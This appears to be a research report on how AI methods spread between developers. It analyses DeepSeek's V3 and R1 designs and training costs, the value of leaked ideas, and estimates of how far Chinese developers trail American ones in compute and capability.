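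*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that outsiders can replicate a breakthrough from very little information, and argues that restricting ideas would be unlikely to work for long. The release dates make this case look stronger than it is. DeepSeek announced its model two months after OpenAI showed the method to the public, but OpenAI had an early version working in some form, called Q*, by November 2023 at the latest, at least a year before DeepSeek's announcement. Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, OpenAI lost most of its secret by releasing a product.

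### Learning an idea and putting it to use

These lags include more than the time it takes to learn an idea. Cottier estimated that Meta took 78 days to go from starting the OPT-175B project to having a trained model, including 33 days for the training run. Meta published four months later. This work took less than seven of the 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and Meta's publication, so Meta apparently started about 16 months after the GPT-3 paper came out. The recipe was already public during those 16 months, so a leaked copy would not have shortened the wait.

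Even a developer that has the recipe must get it to work. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on compute for OPT-175B, with only $1.7 million going to the final training run and the rest to trial runs and preliminary experiments. The final run for RoseTTAFold took four weeks of the seven months, and the team presumably spent most of the remaining time working out and testing the details it didn't know.

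Epoch AI finds the same pattern in recent spending. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could copy finished recipes from the leaders, they would need to experiment far less.

Suppose a rival would need two months to learn an idea on its own, two more for tuning and three for training, so that it would have a working model after seven months. If the idea leaks today, the rival has the model after five months. If the predictor's answer also includes well-chosen settings that cut the tuning to two weeks, the rival has it after three and a half. In this example the settings save a month and a half, almost as much as the two months saved by the idea. The settings are also harder to get elsewhere, since neither a product nor a rumor reveals them.

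### How much stays secret in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less about their language models, and they have since done so. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta issued no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 late.

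*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models. Part of the fall may be due to new criteria and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most expensive models.

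Startups publish little as well. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reprints a *Science* article about an analysis of 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of over $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and together they produced one in every thousand AI papers in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers counted. The analysis did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work. Chinese companies published more than American ones.

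Leading laboratories also leave some safety research unpublished or delay it with long embargoes, according to current and former employees cited in *On closed-door AI safety research*. A company that asked a predictor how to build a safe agent might therefore keep the answer to itself, even if it had not asked for competitive reasons.

In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders guess that the information gained by working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as knowing what an outsider will know 2.5 months later. The median employee they asked gave a similar answer. They rank new algorithms and architectures as historically the least important part of that information. However, they were judging its usefulness for making AI safe, and someone trying to build a competing model would care much more about training details. Buck also already hears a good deal from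 company researchers, so a small group without such contacts would gain more from the same access.

McGrew thinks outsiders are further behind than that. He says people outside the leading laboratories probably no longer see the refinements to reasoning models, and he recalls academic papers that rediscovered things OpenAI had found long before. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also concludes that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, because a meaningful part of the efficiency gains belongs to individual developers, though its data exclude reasoning models. Some of these gains may not transfer at all. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that a company may make improvements that suit only its own combination of models, hardware and agent software.

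These views are easier to reconcile if the main ideas spread within months while the accumulated details stay with the developer. The lags for o1 and AlphaFold 2 fit that reading. This pattern may not last. Buck and Anders expect that a company whose AI systems were speeding up its own research might feel less pressure to release products, and that gossip might stop. Outsiders would then be further behind, and more progress would occur during each month of delay.

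### Ideas also reach the largest developers

The record partly supports most accounts of diffusion, in which a leader invents and followers copy. *Who is leading in AI?* finds that Google, OpenAI and Meta developed a large share of the algorithmic innovations behind language models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. Only 5 of them were DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek's true share may be lower, since developers tend to cite their own work.

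Leading developers also copy ideas. Epoch AI notes that large laboratories still follow the academic literature and can easily study the methods of smaller developers that release their models openly. For example, DeepSeek published a more efficient form of attention and a simpler method of reinforcement learning, and any company with more chips can use both. Researchers also move from universities with little compute to companies with a lot. Schiestle and Imbrie describe another route, in which people building software around a finished model find a trick that improves it, and a leading laboratory later trains the same behavior into the model itself.

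Design ideas flow both ways between small developers and the leaders, which is one reason Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. It cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. That benefit is small compared with a tenfold gap. A small developer also has trouble keeping a new design idea to itself. If it publishes its methods or releases an open model, the leaders get the idea too.

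### How long a leaked answer matters

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models competition between a leading country and a follower, and gives the follower's progress two sources. One is its own research. The other is diffusion, which adds

δ × (F − F_B)

to its rate of progress. Here F is the leader's level, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the speed at which knowledge spreads. The further behind the follower is, the more it has to learn from the leader and the faster it gains.

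Suppose a leak immediately raises the follower's level by k, without closing the whole gap, and that the pace of its own research doesn't change. The follower now has less left to learn, so it gains less from diffusion than it otherwise would have. Its advantage over the case without a leak therefore shrinks with time t:

advantage = k × e^(−δt)

If diffusion alone would close half of the gap in three months, an eighth of the advantage from a leak remains after nine months, compared with about 60% if closing half would take a year. Added up over time, the total advantage is k/δ, where k is the initial advantage and δ is the rate at which diffusion closes the gap, so doubling δ halves the total.

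This simplification may understate the harm from leaks. In the full model, the pace of the follower's own research depends on the level it has reached, so an early gain can compound instead of fading. The model also stops diffusion once the follower takes the lead, which leaves out the fact that leaders regularly copy from smaller developers.

δ probably varies a lot between answers. Once a developer releases a product that uses an answer, competitors can see that it works, and judging by o1, the best-equipped of them need only a few months to follow. A leak shortly before the release would therefore help them little. If the developer keeps the answer internal, competitors have no product to study, and the answer could stay valuable for as long as it remains internal. OpenAI kept its early reasoning work internal for at least ten months.

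## What DeepSeek's 2025 models showed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its reasoning method, while OpenAI kept its own secret. DeepSeek released its V3 language model in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later, both with open weights and papers describing how it built them. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, apparently with a tenth of the training compute, and some commentators concluded that good ideas can replace chips. The papers contain enough figures to check much of that claim. They also come about as close as any real publication to giving every rival a detailed design.

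### How V3 saves compute and memory

V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, so each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only part of the network. In most layers, a router picks 8 of 256 small networks, called experts, to process each token, and one additional expert processes every token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, for each token.

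Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) estimate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. By their figures, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 394 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion. The tenfold difference from Llama overstates V3's efficiency, because Llama 3.1 405B is unusually inefficient. Still, V3 outperformed both models on most of DeepSeek's tests.

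A router can select some experts too often, which overloads some chips while others sit idle. The usual remedy penalizes uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias that affects only which experts the router selects. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones.

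DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. As a transformer generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. V3 compresses these results into a smaller set of numbers and needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore takes about 9 gigabytes instead of 66, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. This makes the finished model cheaper to run, though it does little to reduce the cost of pre-training. The savings matter most for reasoning models and agents because they work through long texts.

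The third saving came from 8-bit training. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16 halves the memory it needs and lets the chips calculate faster. Rounding errors can build up over a long run, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25%. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues know of no large open model before V3 that used it.

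### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, starting from the pre-trained base version of V3. It gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic and rewarded correct final answers in the right format, without providing human examples of how to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added training on edited examples and on general tasks.

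Reinforcement learning needs some standard for deciding whether an answer was better than expected. The established method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to set that standard, and this network is usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

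A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the answer's reward and A is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If 4 are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

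The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO keeps two copies of the model's parameters in memory, while PPO keeps three. However, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that GRPO users typically need groups of 64 or more answers for training as stable as PPO's, so the extra compute needed to generate answers offsets part of the memory saving.

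GRPO's performance advantage over PPO is smaller than its fame suggests. When DeepSeek compared them on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but nearly caught up after DeepSeek changed one setting from 0.95 to 1.0. A rival already using PPO could have gained most of the performance improvement by learning to change that setting, though not GRPO's memory savings.

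The method also depends on the model it starts from. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The gains appeared in models with at least 32 billion parameters. This is direct evidence for Forethought's argument that reinforcement learning helps larger models more, but size may not be the only reason. DeepSeek later trained a 7-billion-parameter model that specialized in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for its standard version.

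R1 was still a weak agent. It could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt takes so long. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 42.0% for the earlier V3.

### Checking the compute and the cost

Applying the earlier approximation for training compute to V3's active parameters gives

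6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. The figure of 250 billion operations per token includes that work and gives a total of 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

The reported chip time fits these totals. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which together processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, according to Zhao and colleagues. At that speed, processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, close to the 2.664 million in the technical report. Zhao and colleagues also measured 385 trillion operations per second on each chip, about 39% of its 16-bit maximum. At that rate, 2.664 million chip-hours again comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

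DeepSeek reported all these figures itself, so their consistency doesn't prove them true. Anyone can count the released model's parameters, and the claimed speed is well within what the chips can do, but the amount of training text is much harder for outsiders to check.

DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. It assumed the same rate when it reported R1's training cost in an expanded version of the R1 paper, published months after the model.

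| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

The first three rows add up to the widely cited $5.6 million. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that this figure excludes earlier research and all experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and it is based on an hourly price for the chips rather than the cost of buying a cluster. DeepSeek has not published its spending on experiments. If the final run took the same share of total compute as it did for Meta's OPT-175B, V3 would have needed about $20 million of compute.

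R1's share of the cost, $294,000, is even easier to misread because it excludes trial runs on a smaller model and, more importantly, the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. The figure is a fair guide for developers starting from V3, which any developer can do because DeepSeek released it. A group with 256 H800s would need over 14 months to repeat V3's pre-training but only 24 days to repeat R1's additional training.

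Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, in line with the figures above. Its estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but this is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in the later stages of training. The tenfold difference between the two models therefore depends on a guess about o1. DeepSeek's own comparison also shows that R1 did not match o1 at everything.

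| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

### Ingenuity, the trend, or borrowing

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that American restrictions may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. V3's design gives this view some support. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with export rules, with links between chips in the same machine that run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. To reduce traffic between machines, DeepSeek limited its router to sending each token to at most four of them. It also wrote software that moves data while the chips are calculating.

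This kind of ingenuity mostly makes up for restricted access to chips, so a company without those restrictions would gain less from copying it. DeepSeek would probably have preferred more chips, too. Zhao and colleagues say that their network design could connect 16,384 of them, but that they deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

Dario Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, was less impressed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he called V3 "not a unique breakthrough" and said its cost was in line with what he expected by then. Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his estimate that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models 7 to 10 months older, at a good deal lower cost. Amodei's essay argues for keeping export controls, so he had a reason to play down what DeepSeek had done without the best chips.

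His claim can be tested with figures from testimony to Congress by Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress. Fist compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed about as well and reportedly finished training eight months earlier. By one estimate, Sonnet took 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 11 times as much as V3. Fist assumes that the compute needed for a given performance usually falls by a factor of 4 each year, which is a factor of only 2.5 over eight months. The remaining factor of about 4 would be due to DeepSeek's own efforts.

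The remainder is smaller with different figures. The LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes Amodei as saying that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, and DeepSeek was ahead of the trend by a factor of 2. At the rate of 16× a year that Scher measured for developers catching up, costs would fall 6× in eight months, enough to explain the whole difference. V3 was therefore somewhere between an ordinary follower and a moderately exceptional one, and none of these figures supports the idea that it changed the economics of the field.

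Much of the efficiency also came from ideas that others had already shown to work. Only 5 of 17 innovations in V3 were DeepSeek's own. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) notes that the French company Mistral had released a mixture-of-experts model in late 2023. DeepSeek took the idea much further, since V3 uses under 6% of its parameters for each token, compared with about 28% in Mistral's model. DeepSeek also invented the attention compression and the method for balancing the experts.

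It is harder to tell whether rivals' outputs helped DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says DeepSeek did not add such text on purpose. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs. Rivals' outputs can't have been essential to learning to reason, because DeepSeek released its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which improved under reinforcement learning, before OpenAI released o1.

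A small developer that had to choose between the recipe for R1 and a large collection of its answers would still have done better with the answers. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size trained only on 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning, scored 72.6%.

### Who used the published methods

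GRPO had been public for seven months when OpenAI released o1, and for eleven when R1 appeared. *DeepDiver* (2025) used it in May to train a model to search the web. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) proposed a modified version in July, and *SmartSnap* (2025) used it in December to train agents that collect evidence of their own success. Three papers are a small sample, but their dates suggest that people adopted the method more because of R1's performance than because of the original publication, much as demonstrations of GPT-3 had attracted more interest than its paper.

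Some followers used DeepSeek's finished models as well as its ideas. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system for running V3 and R1 on Huawei's own chips, five months after R1's release. *Assembly of Experts*, from the same month, describes new models made by combining the parameters of DeepSeek's, which avoids most of the cost of training. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs all of V3 on a server costing about $10,000. According to Epoch AI, Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

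A predictor's answer about design would contain no trained parameters, so it would not have allowed any of these shortcuts. The design alone therefore helped other builders less than the burst of activity after R1 suggests.

The leading American companies no longer describe their models in enough detail for outsiders to know how much they gained from DeepSeek's methods. If a leader lacked something as good as DeepSeek's attention compression, adopting it would have cut its memory needs by the same factor as a follower's, and saved it more money because it serves more users. If it already had an equivalent, only the followers gained. OpenAI had its own reinforcement learning method long before R1, so it probably learned little from GRPO. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion wondered whether R1-Zero's result, that a model can learn to reason without human examples, was already obvious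 to the big laboratories, but they haven't said whether it was.

### What a design like V3's would have been worth

V3's design greatly shortened its training time on the chips DeepSeek had. If V3 had needed as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 405B, training it on the same cluster would have taken about 18 months instead of 54 days. Even if half of that saving is due to Llama being a poor comparison, the design sped up training as much as having several times as many chips would have.

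Developers with plenty of chips could also have used V3's design. Zhao and colleagues list Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Yet Meta released an open model that V3 outperformed with a tenth of the compute per token. Something other than compute was holding Meta back, and an answer describing V3's design in early 2024 might have helped it more than it would have helped a university with 256 chips. It is not publicly known whether Meta lacked the ideas or had them and preferred a simpler design that was less likely to fail.

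A predictor could also have saved DeepSeek some failed experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two approaches that did not work at scale: rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and searching through possible answers as game-playing programs do. DeepSeek cautions that others might still succeed with them. DeepSeek's early experiments with small models also failed, and a developer that could test only such models might have concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't teach reasoning. A prediction that it works with a stronger starting model would have corrected the mistake.

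DeepSeek is one company, and it had already tested most of V3's design on an earlier model and knew how to run a large cluster. Its results cannot show what it would have achieved with a good answer and weaker engineers, or how many experiments an answer would have replaced.

Liang has consistently named chips as the main problem. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek's "problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips" (quoted by Fist). In July 2026 he said that China's AI industry trailed America's by 6 to 18 months, mainly because of limited computing power and not a lack of talent (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). A founder is unlikely to say in public that his staff are short of ideas, so these statements alone are weak evidence. The network built for eight times as many chips as DeepSeek could deploy is better evidence, because the company had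 planned for that expansion before anyone asked Liang to explain a gap.

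## How far behind developers with less compute are in 2026

If a lack of chips is holding Chinese developers back, as Liang says, their lag should roughly match their compute shortage. The best available estimates suggest that it does. Leading American developers have about ten times as much compute. In the most careful test of 2026, the best Chinese model was about eight months behind, which is close to the lag that a tenfold shortage should produce. But Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, which may hide a shortage of ideas.

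### The gap in compute

Pilz and Khan, in a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, project that the top five American developers have on average about ten times the compute of the top five Chinese ones, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18 times. They estimate that DeepSeek's chips can together do the work of about 35,000 of Nvidia's B300s. One B300 does the work of roughly 2.5 of the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. If all those chips could work together as efficiently as the V3 cluster did, they would repeat V3's pre-training in about 30 hours instead of 54 days. So DeepSeek is short of compute only in comparison with its American competitors.

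The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues for restricting chip exports. In 2025 the US government was considering letting Nvidia sell its B30A chip to China. The B30A is over 12 times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia could sell there only in limited numbers. In *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), IFP called such sales a substantial departure from the policy of denying powerful compute to rivals. Because IFP has a position on exports, its estimates need to be compared with other people's.

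National totals give similar ratios. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to show that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven, which Dan Wang also gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a ratio of nine. These totals count chips by location, so China's share leaves out the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

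Smuggling makes China's total compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. China had acquired roughly 1.2 million more through legal purchases or its own production, so its total could have been between 1.5 and 2.8 million.

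More recently, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, reported that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, if each takes about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the equivalent in H100s is probably higher.

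Prices also suggest a shortage of chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips overseas, and that a rack of B300s now costs $2.8 million on the black market. *字节跳动、腾讯、阿里、Deepseek、智谱、Kimi，陷入算力饥渴* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, describes six developers, including ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, as starved of computing power. A developer that mainly lacked ideas would have little reason to pay such prices for research, but it might still pay them to serve its customers. The prices are therefore better evidence that chips are scarce than that the shortage keeps the models behind.

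### How CAISI measured the lag

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's new open-weight model. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model the center had evaluated and was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI adapted its scoring method from school examinations. A plain count of correct answers treats easy and hard questions alike. The method instead uses the whole record of which models solved which tasks to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task at the same time. It assumes that the chance of success is

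p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. If its ability is higher by 1, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if higher by 2, 88%. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

It then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By this model, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

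CAISI estimated the gap in months by comparing trend lines through the best American and Chinese models over time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. American models had therefore gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, the 28-point statistical margin on V4's score equals only about two weeks, and the choice of tests affects the estimate far more.

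Two of the nine tests were held out, meaning their questions are not public, so developers can't train on them. One is a private set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The other is PortBench, a test built by CAISI in which a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
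| PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified, although both test software engineering. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores, so V4's results don't necessarily mean that DeepSeek trained it for the public test. A simpler explanation is that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones better than the public tests, which have become too easy. In mathematics, for example, all four models scored 90% or more.

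CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, and a Chinese lag is convenient evidence that the controls work. CAISI chose the tests in advance, which limited its freedom to pick favorable results. It also checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on graduate-level science. Outsiders can't check PortBench in the same way because CAISI has not published it.

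V4 was also cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Prices include profit margins, so they are only indirect evidence of efficiency, but they suggest that DeepSeek doesn't lack ideas for running a model of a given ability cheaply.

### Why other measures show a smaller gap

DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. The gap looks even smaller in the benchmark results it published, which CAISI points out would place V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. V4 did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had left out. DeepSeek need not have cheated, because developers naturally report the tests they have worked on most.

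The smallest published gap is 2.7%, from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, but that percentage means very little. In March, Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard with 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026), a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464. Arena scores come from people voting between two anonymous answers, and they have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. A 39-point lead on Arena's scale means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

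Even 56% is a poor measure of a lag in ability, because many of the questions people ask are easy for both models. Voters may also prefer an answer for its style, or fail to notice that it is wrong.

The difference between votes and tests of hard tasks became obvious with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's comparison of coding for the front end, the part of a website that users see. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in text, at a 40% lower cost. Chris McGuire says in Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Moonshot compared K3 to the best American models, and he agrees that it is probably the most capable Chinese model.

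Government testers were less impressed by K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports joint testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, describes K3 as "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". Both findings can be true, since building a web page and breaking into a system are different skills, but neither shows how far K3 lags overall.

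AISI also compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 tests of specific hacking skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that the best open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the figures are AISI's. In those figures, V4 falls between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which puts it five to eight months behind. This fits CAISI's estimate fairly well. The lag at the shorter end of AISI's range is for a different Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack, and those results are more relevant to agents than the short tests.

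### Whether the gap is widening

The published figures don't show a clear trend, partly because they compare different groups of models. AISI compares open and closed models and finds that the gap in hacking ability narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month figure from Mozilla, which promotes open software and so has an interest in open models looking good. CAISI, which compares countries, describes a steady American lead of roughly eight months. Its earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also found that the most capable Chinese model at the time was behind the leading American ones (CAISI, 2025).

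Later estimates are slightly longer. In November 2026 Wang put the lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Liang's range of 6 to 18 months covers most of these figures.

All the tests compare released models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead is up to three months longer than the gap between release dates.

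Future policy will also affect the gap. The US could trade away some of its controls in a deal with China, or it could enforce them strictly. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than either.

Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, thinks the lead in months understates the American advantage, because a developer with more compute can run more AI researchers as AI systems take over more of the research. If so, a shortage of compute would also become a shortage of ideas, and the distinction between the two would matter less. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US does not. On Pilz and Khan's averages, pooling the compute of the top five Chinese developers would reduce the gap with a typical American leader from 10× to 2×.

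### Can the compute gap explain the lag?

To compare a lag in months with a ratio of compute, we need to know how fast the leaders' effective compute grows. The world's stock of AI chips grows by about 3.3× a year, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the leading developers' compute grows slightly faster, at 4× a year, and software progress multiplies that growth by a further 3 to 10, then effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor G of 12 to 40 a year.

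If a follower is m months behind, it has as much effective compute as the leader had m months ago. The gap in effective compute, k, is therefore

k = G^(m/12)

| Lag | Gap if G = 12 | Gap if G = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| 4 months | 2.3× | 3.4× |
| 6 months | 3.5× | 6.3× |
| 8 months | 5.2× | 12× |
| 12 months | 12× | 40× |

The eight-month lag reported by CAISI corresponds to a compute gap of about 5× to 12×. A tenfold difference in physical compute falls within that range, so it could account for the whole lag even if Chinese developers' ideas were just as good as their competitors'. Conversely, a tenfold compute gap implies a lag of 7.5 to 11 months.

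This is a fairly weak consistency check. At the low end of the range, Chinese developers would have to be getting almost twice as much out of each chip as the Americans, and at the high end slightly less than them, so the check could easily miss a modest advantage in ideas on either side. If the true lag is only four months, Chinese developers must be using their compute three to four times as efficiently as the Americans, and a lack of ideas would be an even less likely explanation for why they are behind.

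The estimate of the compute gap is also uncertain. Pilz and Khan's interval runs from 6× to 18×, which gives a predicted lag of 6 to 14 months. Their figure is an average over five developers, while the lag refers to the best Chinese model. DeepSeek's shortage may be more or less than tenfold, depending on which American developer we compare it with.

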